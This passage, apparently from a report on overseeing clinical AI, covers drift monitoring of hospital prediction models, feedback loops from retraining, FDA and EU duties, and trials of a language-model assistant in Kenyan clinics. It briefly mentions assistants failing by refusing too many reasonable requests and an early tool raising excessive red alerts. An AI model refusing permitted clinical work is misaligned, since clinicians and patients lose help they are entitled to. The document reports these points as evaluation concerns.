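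Much of that gain comes from assuming that the hospital knows the model's old PPV exactly. In practice, the hospital has to estimate the model's starting performance, and both the model and the way clinicians use it may change during monitoring. Feng and colleagues designed their version for these conditions, with an alarm limit that is recalculated as data arrive.

A monitoring alarm does not identify its cause. If a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its positive predictive value (PPV) falls from 20% to 15% when prevalence drops from 3.0% to 2.2%, even though sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Retraining would not fix that, but the hospital might raise the model's threshold.

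*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts two aims of monitoring: repeating the original validation to see whether performance has changed, and exposing as few patients as possible to a faulty model. A hospital with the second aim should sometimes act before it has nine months of evidence, especially if pausing the model would do little harm.

### When a successful model looks wrong

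Monitoring becomes much harder when a model's alerts lead to effective treatment. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a correctly predicted risk of 20%, so 200 would have the event without extra treatment. The alerts prompt treatment that halves the risk, and only 100 patients have the event. When predicted and observed events are compared, the model now appears to predict twice the actual risk, and the alerts for the 100 patients whose events were prevented count as false alarms.

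If the hospital retrains the model on these patients, the model will learn that their risk is 10%. With an alert threshold of 15%, alerts for such patients will stop, staff will no longer give the extra treatment, and 100 more patients will have the event. Retraining again would restore the alerts, so the model could alternate between useful and harmful versions.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this naive updating. They note that repeated updates can also settle at a stable but misleading value. In their example, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score could settle at 30%, which leads to partial treatment and keeps the patient's real risk at 30%. The model looks perfectly calibrated, but the patient would have been better off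 with full treatment.

A model can also make its predictions come true. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A patient with failing lungs who has had a stem-cell transplant gets a prediction of 9%, is refused ECMO, and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for the next similar patient. This loop is more dangerous than the other loop because the model seems to become more accurate as it does more harm, so ordinary monitoring doesn't detect the problem.

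### Proposed corrections and their limits

The simplest correction, checking the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment, can fail because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose that half of the 1,000 patients look ill and have a real risk of 30%, while the other half look well and have a risk of 10%. If clinicians treat those who look ill, the untreated patients have a risk of 10%, half the predicted 20%, and a correct model again appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

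Feng and colleagues show that such data can still reveal drift in calibration if either of two conditions holds. The first is that treatment depends only on the score and other recorded facts, so the untreated patients at each score are representative. The second is that the bias from clinicians' choices stays constant over time. Under the second condition, a steady rate of 10% among untreated patients in the example would be normal, and a rise to 15% would signal drift.

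Both conditions may fail on a ward. A nurse may react to a patient's gray skin, which the record does not mention, and may rely on the alerts more as she gets used to them. If staff treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated high-risk patients remain to test the model on. Feng and colleagues used simulations to study how such over-trust can delay detection.

Statisticians can instead give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble those clinicians usually treat. This requires a good estimate of each patient's chance of treatment, which changes with clinicians' trust in the model. If such patients almost never go untreated, the few who do can dominate the result.

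Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Clinicians treat these patients according to normal practice, and the developer fits the next version of the model to their data. Patients who had a score but went untreated cannot replace this group. The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women at high risk, so a model retrained on those women would underestimate their risk.

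Using a holdout set puts the patients in it at higher risk. If the hospital in the example holds out 50 of its 1,000 patients, about five more will have the event than with no holdout set. The hospital will observe about ten events among the 50, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk of roughly 10% to 34%, so it still cannot rule out a true risk of 10%. Holding out 250 patients narrows the interval to about 15% to 25%, but raises the number of additional events to 25.

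Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout set, because the alternatives expose all patients to inaccurate scores. The comparison with naive retraining supports them, since naive retraining led to 100 more events. An ethics board might still hesitate to withhold an alert that has been shown to save lives. A holdout set is much easier to justify for the many models without such evidence, because nobody knows that the patients in it are losing anything. The holdout set could also show whether the alerts help.

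Balcarcel and colleagues discuss further options. Researchers can randomize whole units to use the model or not, but such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Researchers can also build a model that estimates each patient's risk with and without treatment. This addresses the problem directly but ideally requires data from randomized trials. With ordinary records, it depends on the data including everything that influenced treatment.

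A hospital that can do none of this can at least record how staff responded to each alert. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if clinicians usually follow a model's advice, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign of success. In that case, the hospital should look for other evidence of drift before it retrains the model, and it should not automate retraining.

### Who has to monitor

Most legal duties fall on developers and apply only to medical devices. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page, manufacturers must report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it recurred. They normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection.

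US hospitals must report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They do not have to report malfunctions, such as a sepsis device that stops raising alerts for a weekend, if no patient is known to have been harmed. A hospital that regards its sepsis model as part of the record system, rather than a device, might not report anything to the FDA.

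| Duty | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report deaths and serious injuries (US) | Yes | Yes |
| Report malfunctions (US) | No | Yes, if they could cause death or serious injury |
| Track the performance of authorized sepsis software (US) | No | Yes |
| Surveillance under EU device law | Only for models it makes itself | Yes |
| Monitoring under the EU's AI Act, from August 2028 | Watch for risks and suspend use if necessary | Yes, under a written plan |

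The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyze experience with their products throughout the products' lifetimes. They must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and write regular safety reports for devices in class IIa or above. A hospital that makes its own model under the Article 5(5) exemption must review its experience with the model and correct any problems. The AI Act will also require developers to actively collect performance data, and hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the developer's instructions. Great Britain tightened its surveillance rules for manufacturers in June 2025.

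These laws leave the monitoring method largely open. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* notes that neither the FDA nor European authorities specify how to detect drift. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked what developers and hospitals measure, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. It stated that the document was not guidance and proposed no policy change. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported that the FDA still had to finalize its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime.

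Hospitals want developers to remain responsible for monitoring. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association argues that vendors must be responsible for the tools they sell, because hospitals often cannot see how the tools work, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor them. Both points are fair, but a vendor won't know that a hospital has changed its lactate analyzer unless the hospital tells it, so hospitals have to do some of the monitoring themselves.

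The association also asked FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to decision support that is exempt from device law, arguing that hospitals often build such tools for a short period, such as six months. This is a good reason to exempt temporary tools from the standards, but a weak one for a risk score that runs for years, because no regulator has reviewed that score and monitoring may be the only outside check on it.

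### Changes approved in advance

When monitoring shows that a device needs retraining, its developer may have to submit the new version to the FDA, and the old version stays in use during the review. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of this delay. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the developer can then make the listed changes without a new submission.

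A plan might allow the developer of a sepsis model to retrain the model every year with the same inputs, as long as sensitivity stays above 80% at each test site. Such a plan would probably not cover adding children to the intended patients. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

Plans are optional, but a developer that relies on one has to stay within it. The plans put no duty on hospitals, even though a hospital may receive a new version that needs a different threshold. A careful buyer would ask in the contract for advance notice of each update and time to run it silently before use.

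A plan also needs a sound retraining method. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worried that bias from naive updating could go undetected if developers were allowed to update models without fresh approval. A reviewer can reduce that risk by asking how the developer will account for patients whom the alerts helped. The EU's AI Act similarly allows changes that the developer has defined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

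### What hospitals do, and what it costs

Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists, mostly in the United States, and found no example of a well-resourced, structured monitoring program, even at large academic hospitals. One chief medical informatics officer said his institution had monitored nothing five years earlier and then began with one check a year. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but monitoring may be quite modest at some of the 58% of hospitals that reported monitoring all or most of their models in 2024.

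The specialists knew that models' performance declines but disagreed about whose job it was to watch for it. A machine-learning researcher thought it was not his role, and others thought hospital IT departments were too busy keeping older systems running. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum" and argue that hospitals also have an incentive not to monitor their models, since they may avoid liability for harms they never knew about. That motive is hard to prove from interviews, and lack of time would produce much the same behavior.

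Staff time is a large part of the cost of monitoring. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to decide whether an alert was correct, a model that produces 100 alerts a month takes about 17 hours of review. A hospital with 20 such models would need two full-time reviewers for the alerts alone, and more time to check for missed cases. Automatic labels from the record are much cheaper, but they repeat the faults of the original labels. Skilled staff are also hard to keep. One specialist described training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them.

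Ready-made tools could lower the cost of monitoring, but few exist. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that no standardized tools or datasets exist for monitoring AI after deployment. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds that most published methods deal with one part of the problem, and that only a few reports describe monitoring in operation.

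One of the interviewed specialists proposed copying the rules for hospital laboratories. US laboratories must check even FDA-approved tests locally, submit to inspections, and name a responsible director. Similar rules for models would address the lack of oversight more directly than more recommendations would, although small hospitals would need help paying for compliance.

### Why incident reports miss model errors

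Hospitals have long relied on staff to report equipment failures. A broken pump is obvious to the person using it, but a decline in a model's performance shows up only across many patients. At San Diego, each nurse received about 1.65 alerts a month. If the PPV there fell from 20% to 15%, a nurse would see about one more false alert a year.

Missed cases are even less visible, because no alert appears on the screen. If the patient then gets worse, staff will usually blame the illness. A fault that affects a small group of patients is also hard to recognize. One specialist told Owens and colleagues that several nurses might each notice a single failure, months apart, and nobody would connect the failures.

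The American Hospital Association notes that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for problems such as differences between the training data and the hospital's patients.

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its voluntary reporting network to AI errors in 2026. It also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Of these, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including software that writes notes, and the respondents may not be typical. But if people in these roles are often unsure whether they have seen an error, a low number of reports is weak evidence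 that errors are rare.

### ECRI's work for the FDA

In November 2026, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. He gave no timetable or contract value, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the award on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will include an advisory group of US hospitals, recruit until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data, and publish the results on public dashboards.

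Pooling data could solve the problem of small numbers. Twenty hospitals with 100 alerts a month each would produce 900 alerts in about two weeks. But an average over 20 hospitals could hide a broken data feed at one of them, so each hospital would still need to watch its own inputs. The project also concerns medical devices and gives ECRI no enforcement power. Unless it includes the models inside record systems that FDA has never reviewed, it will miss many of the predictions that ward staff see.

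### Who may switch a model off

Schabacker also told hospitals to answer the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides this into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. A bedside nurse can override the tool for her own patient, but suspending it and bringing it back need named people. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends pairing monitoring with assigned ownership and "stop rules".

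A workable procedure for a sepsis model could look like this:

1. Before launch, the governance committee sets the stop rules. For example, the alerts go off if 5% of patients have had no score for two hours, or if the daily number of alerts doubles without an obvious reason.
2. A senior clinician on call, day and night, can suspend the alerts without asking the committee or the vendor.
3. The model keeps running silently, so that engineers can find the fault.
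4. A notice in every chart tells staff that the alerts are off, and nurses go back to screening patients by hand.
5. Clinicians review the patients whom the model scored while it was faulty, starting with those still in the hospital who had no alert.
6. The hospital informs the developer and makes any reports that the law requires.
7. Someone other than the engineer who fixed the model approves its return, after a silent test on current patients.

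Stopping a model too readily can also harm patients. In the earlier worked example, the model saved four lives among 10,000 admissions. If that is a year's admissions, a week without the model would lead to fewer than 0.1 extra deaths on average, so the clinician on call can reasonably stop it first and investigate later. For a system as effective as CONCERN was in its trial, with one fewer death for every 250 patients, the same week would lead to nearly one extra death. The stop rules for such a system should be stricter about what counts as a fault, and the hospital needs a good substitute ready.

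Health Data Management suggests using drills and incident reviews to test the procedure. A drill would be most informative at three in the morning, when the engineers are at home and the nurses have the least help screening by hand.

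## Language-model assistants

The tests and stop rules described so far suit a model that gives each patient one score. Many clinicians now use assistants based on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can answer almost anything a user types. An assistant may suggest diagnoses, criticize a treatment plan or draft a note. Regulators call these models generative AI, a term that also covers models that create images or other content.

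AI Consult has the strongest evidence from real care of any language-model assistant. Penda Health runs it in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues describe it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). When a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can choose to open, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

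### Why open text is harder to test

AI Consult uses written instructions with examples to separate yellow alerts from red ones. In early tests the tool raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, and Penda's staff had to make the instructions more lenient. Every rewrite needs another test because nobody can calculate in advance how new wording will change the alerts. With a sepsis model, which has a numerical threshold, a hospital can count how many alerts a threshold of 6 or 8 would have produced last month.

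Open text also has no single outcome to check it against. A sepsis prediction can be checked against whether the patient developed sepsis under a given definition, but two doctors can write different plans for the same cough and both be right. Testers therefore need clinicians to grade the answers, and the result depends partly on who the graders are.

A language model's answers vary between runs. If a model gives good advice on a case nine times out of ten, a tester who submits the case once will usually miss the bad advice. Testers have to submit each case several times and in different wordings, then report how often the advice changes in a way that matters.

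Updates are a further problem. Many assistants use a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build products on, and its developer can change it without asking the hospital or the company that sells the assistant. A new prompt or set of reference documents can also change the answers. Penda designed AI Consult to work with any model in place of GPT-4o, which is convenient, but test results for one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform.

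Most of the other requirements apply unchanged. The developer still has to state who should use the assistant and for which patients, and testers still need a fixed version and patients similar to the hospital's own. Silent evaluation works in much the same way, with clinicians grading advice that nobody treating the patient has seen. Subgroup checks, incident reports and a named person who can switch the software off remain as important.

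AUROC and calibration mostly do not apply, because the assistant gives no probability. A hospital can still measure the share of red alerts that reviewers consider correct, which corresponds to PPV, and it can check visits marked green for errors the assistant missed.

### Results from Kenyan clinics

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and often work without a doctor to consult. Two large studies compared Penda's clinicians with and without AI Consult. Korom and colleagues, who include staff of Penda and OpenAI, ran a quality improvement study in which half the clinicians had the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool.

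| | Quality improvement study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 16 clinics |
| Quality of care, as graded from records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher with the tool, and of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Patients' results | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

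Neither difference in patients' results was statistically significant. In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably reversed because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. At the largest clinic, 1,088 of 1,489 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did.

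The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. A smaller benefit would be hard to detect because only about 2% of patients have a treatment failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if it randomized clinicians instead of patients.

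The better grades are encouraging but not conclusive, because in both studies the graders worked from written records. AI Consult checks what clinicians write, so it could improve the notes more than the care. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and clinicians with the tool were slightly less likely to identify patients at risk of diabetes. They spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics.

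Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was good, clinicians' main mistake was probably not following all of it.

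This problem differs from the one with sepsis alerts, which nurses often have good reason to dismiss. Penda's clinicians had far less reason to dismiss the tool's advice, although "appropriate advice" is an easier standard to meet than a correct prediction. Korom and colleagues found that the tool's effect grew once Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use it, which also suggests that uptake limits the benefit.

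### Harmful advice

The trial found no sign that AI Consult harmed patients. Six patients died and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Reviews disagree about how safe the advice is. When Penda introduced an earlier version in 2024, its own quality team audited 100 cases and rated none of the advice as unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024 from 16 Kenyan clinics, probably Penda's. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of the records (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups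 must have applied different standards or reviewed different kinds of cases.

Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they were not accepting everything the assistant wrote. The tool also helped remove a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 encounters, which is more than 67, but these counts do not reflect how serious each error was. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice also found that doctors often follow a language model's errors.

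### Benchmark scores and patient outcomes

Language models do much better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or written cases, than the Kenyan trial's outcome suggests. Korom and colleagues note that the best models often outperform physicians on these benchmarks. Most other evidence is also indirect. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Sautmann and Schwartz, 2026) says that researchers typically evaluate these models retrospectively. The Kenyan trial was one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

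A benchmark case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, and the score depends only on the model's answer. In a clinic, the model receives only what the clinician has typed. The clinician must then act on the answer for it to affect the patient, and the patient may recover regardless of treatment.

Experts approved of 92% of the red-alert advice in the trial, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. Current models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, which is old by now, but even a perfect model could raise expert approval by only eight points. Penda might therefore gain more from getting clinicians to act on good advice. A stronger model might help more in visits marked green, where the assistant may have missed an error altogether.

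These results come from one network of clinics and may not apply to hospital wards. Hospital doctors have more training, which leaves fewer errors for an assistant to correct, but their patients are sicker, so each correction could matter more.

### How the US and the EU classify these assistants

In the United States, the four criteria for decision support also apply to language models. An assistant that reads a doctor's notes and offers options with reasons could meet them and avoid regulation as a device. It would not meet them if it analyzed scans or advised on urgent decisions. This makes the criteria hard to apply to a general assistant, because the same doctor may ask it about both chronic back pain and a possible stroke.

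The requirement that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation is also hard to apply to language models. A model can give a reason for every answer, but it generates the reason the same way it generates the answer, so a convincing reason does not show that the advice is right. Links to guidelines are more useful if the clinician has time to read them.

Few of these products have been through FDA review. MedTech Dive reports that most of the AI devices the agency has authorized do not include generative AI. One that does is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface that follows a fixed protocol. This design avoids much of the difficulty of testing open-ended text, because the language model does not choose the treatment. Tools that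 only write up consultations may not count as medical devices.

In the EU, an assistant that its developer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients falls under the same rules as predictive models. It is a medical device in class IIa or higher and will count as high-risk under the AI Act. A general chatbot whose developer gives it no medical purpose is not a medical device, even if doctors consult it every day. But a hospital that connects such a chatbot to its records and instructs it to check diagnoses has given it a medical purpose, and must then either meet the conditions for devices made in-house or take on the duties of a manufacturer.

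### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no change of policy. FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The paper leaves the existing policy on decision support unchanged, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

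FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes, how independently it acts and the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. At the same level of independence, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank as lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

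AI Consult and an imaginary hospital product show how the axes might work in practice.

| Product | Independence | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Directs action: a red alert suggests a change and the clinician decides | Limited for an unnecessary cream, severe for a missed case of meningitis |
| A ward assistant that prepares orders for blood tests and antibiotics when it suspects sepsis | Acts under supervision: a doctor approves the orders | Severe if it misses sepsis, usually less so if it treats a well patient |

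AI Consult doesn't fit at a single point on the second axis, because primary care covers both minor and fatal conditions. A cautious regulator would judge it by its most dangerous task, though that could require a great deal of evidence for a tool that mostly comments on coughs and rashes. The ward assistant's position on the first axis depends on how carefully doctors check its orders. If they approve nearly every order without reading it, the assistant is in effect acting alone.

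FDA is also considering whether to rate software for patients as riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to recognize an error. A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make firm advice less directive. A long conversation could start with general information and end with an instruction, so FDA would assess both single answers and how conversations are likely to develop.

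The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria with worked examples. The Chamber argues that otherwise companies will describe similar products differently, and sharp boundaries will encourage them to design products around the categories rather than the risk. Developers reportedly already remove time-sensitive alerts to stay outside device law, which gives that concern some support. The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing software as riskier by default, because the risk depends on what happens between the output and any clinical action.

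### Testing an assistant like a clinician

Testing every possible question is impractical, so FDA proposes a "competency-based" assessment, loosely modeled on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test the assistant on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. They would have to test the finished product, with its prompts and safety filters, because results for the foundation model alone could be misleading.

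Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers obtain FDA clearance, lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover. Some concern safety, such as recognizing an emergency, staying within the intended use and admitting uncertainty. Others cover medical knowledge, dose calculations, clear communication and performance across groups of patients. One directly addresses variation between runs, which testers would check by repeating a question, rewording it and changing the order of the information. An assistant could also fail by refusing too many reasonable requests.

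A high score on a public benchmark could reflect memorization, because the foundation model may have been trained on text that included the questions. FDA asks whether independent organizations could keep secret test sets, which would prevent much of such memorization and let buyers compare products.

The people who grade an assistant's answers should be independent of the developers of both the assistant and its foundation model, and FDA would apply the same rule to a language model used as a grader. In Penda's results, for example, physician graders found 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, found 22% fewer. GPT-4.1 may have detected errors that the physicians missed, or it may have graded notes more leniently when they were written with the help of a similar model, and a hospital that used only the automatic grades could not tell which.

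For clinical confirmation, FDA describes five methods:

- testing on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", which is the same as silent evaluation
- conversations with actors playing patients
- clinicians' review of real cases
- a prospective study, which could be a randomized trial

FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. It asks what the assistant's answers should be compared with, such as the consensus of a panel or the performance of a typical clinician. According to the law firm WSGR, it also recognizes that the clinician and the assistant may need to be tested together. The Kenyan trial supports testing them together, because a silent evaluation of AI Consult would have shown that its advice was mostly good, but not that clinicians would fail to act on so much of it.

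The Chamber opposes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, with a clear account of where the assistant is unreliable. This differs less from FDA's proposal than the wording suggests, since several of the benchmark elements are such tasks. But the objection to the word is reasonable, because a model that matches a doctor's examination score lacks the doctor's years of treating patients under supervision.

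Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups consider developers best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is true of benchmarks, which need access to the software and large numbers of test cases, but less true of clinical confirmation, because a developer cannot know how a particular hospital's doctors will use the answers.

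*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the more basic problem that FDA does not explain how to write design requirements for software with varying outputs. Developers normally derive a test's pass mark from these requirements. Without them, a developer could run all ten kinds of benchmark and still have no principled way to decide whether a score of 92% is good enough.

### Foundation models and agents

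A company that builds an assistant on another company's model may know little about how that model was made. FDA asks whether foundation-model developers would submit confidential "master files" that would describe the training data, known failures and plans for updates. An assistant's developer could then refer FDA to the file without seeing it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and that the assistant's developer would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

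The files would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that foundation-model developers have limited incentive to disclose. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has instead required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Neither approach ensures that a hospital sees the information. A buyer can ask for a contract that fixes the model's version.

FDA also asks about agents, which plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 98% of the time gets the whole sequence right only 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. The proposed benchmarks would test whether an agent notices tool failures and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. Agents that only arrange appointments or write notes may fall outside FDA's authority. Law360's *FDA 'Competency'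 Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that could perform a doctor's duties.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential idea is that FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it more closely once it is on the market. Developers would rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real answers, and watch for drift. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a premarket study describes one version of a product at one time, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

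A developer could rerun a benchmark every night and quickly notice that a supplier had changed the model, without involving patients. Benchmarks are less useful for detecting harm that depends on real patients or on how clinicians use the advice. If the share of harmful advice doubled from 4% to 8%, clinicians would have to grade about 550 answers from before the change and 550 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At ten minutes per answer, this would take more than 180 hours, and patients would receive the worse advice in the meantime.

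Monitoring after sale therefore cannot fully replace a trial before sale, especially for a product near the severe end of FDA's second axis. For a low-risk assistant, it could reasonably replace some of the pre-sale evidence if FDA were willing to withdraw the product when the monitoring failed or the developer stopped it. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

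When FDA asked about AI devices in general in 2025, device makers and hospitals disagreed about monitoring. Industry groups said existing controls were sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The American Hospital Association wanted oversight to concentrate on higher-risk devices. FDA is now asking how manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others should divide this work for generative AI.

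FDA received more than 500 comments on its August paper, and they gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take months or years. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later. In the meantime, it set policy through decisions on individual products. Developers of language-model assistants may again have to infer the rules from what FDA clears.

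## Who answers for a model's errors

Regulators decide whether a developer may sell a model, but courts usually decide who pays when one harms a patient. Suppose a 74-year-old woman is recovering from a hip operation in a US hospital. At 2 a.m. her heart is racing and she seems confused. The hospital's sepsis model scores her risk just below the alert threshold, so there is no alert, and the nurse attributes her symptoms to the painkillers. A doctor recognizes sepsis at 10 a.m., and the patient dies two days later.

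Her family could sue the clinicians, the hospital and the developer. State law governs most such claims. US courts have decided very few cases about predictive models, so lawyers argue mostly from older cases about doctors, equipment and ordinary software.

| Defendant | What the family must prove | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor | A reasonably careful colleague would have looked further | Vital signs, notes, times when staff opened the chart |
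| Hospital | It answers for its employee's carelessness, or was itself careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the model | Silent evaluation, minutes of the threshold decision, monitoring reports |
| Developer | The model was defective, or the developer carelessly built it or failed to warn of a weakness | Validation results by subgroup, complaints from other hospitals, history of versions |

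### What the family would have to prove

The claim against the nurse is the most familiar. An expert witness would testify to how a competent nurse responds to a confused patient with a racing heart, and the missing alert would be a weak defense. If the product is one of the two FDA-authorized sepsis devices, its label must warn against relying on the output alone, and the family's lawyer could read that warning to the jury.

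The family must also show that the delay more likely than not caused the death. Suppose 30% of patients like her die with prompt treatment and 40% die with late treatment. Of every 40 deaths after late treatment, 30 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the delay caused her death is 25%. The claim fails under the ordinary rule, although some states allow damages for a lost chance of survival.

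A claim about the model must also show that someone would have acted on the alert. If an alert would have led to earlier treatment 55% of the time, the chance that it would have saved the patient is about 14%. At that rate, better alerts would have prevented five or six of the 40 deaths, but no family could prove that their own relative would have survived.

A hospital is generally legally responsible for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses but not the many doctors who work for separate groups. It can also be negligent itself. The family would argue that a reasonable hospital tests a model on its own patients, and could cite the Joint Commission's guidance with CHAI or the survey in which most hospitals with predictive models reported testing them for accuracy. Neither binds a court, but both are evidence of what careful hospitals do.

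Responsibility depends heavily on how the error happened. If the model worked as designed and she was among the one in five cases it misses, the hospital can defend its threshold as a reasonable compromise between missed cases and false alerts. If the log shows that her laboratory results stopped reaching the model at 11 p.m. and nobody noticed, the family has a specific fault to blame. Engineers could rerun the model with the missing results to see whether it would have raised an alert.

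One missed case is weak evidence that a developer's model is defective, because every model misses some. Many states require a patient's family to show that a safer design was feasible. It would help to test two models on the same patients or to run the patient's record through a rival product. Some courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, which leaves the family to sue for negligence.

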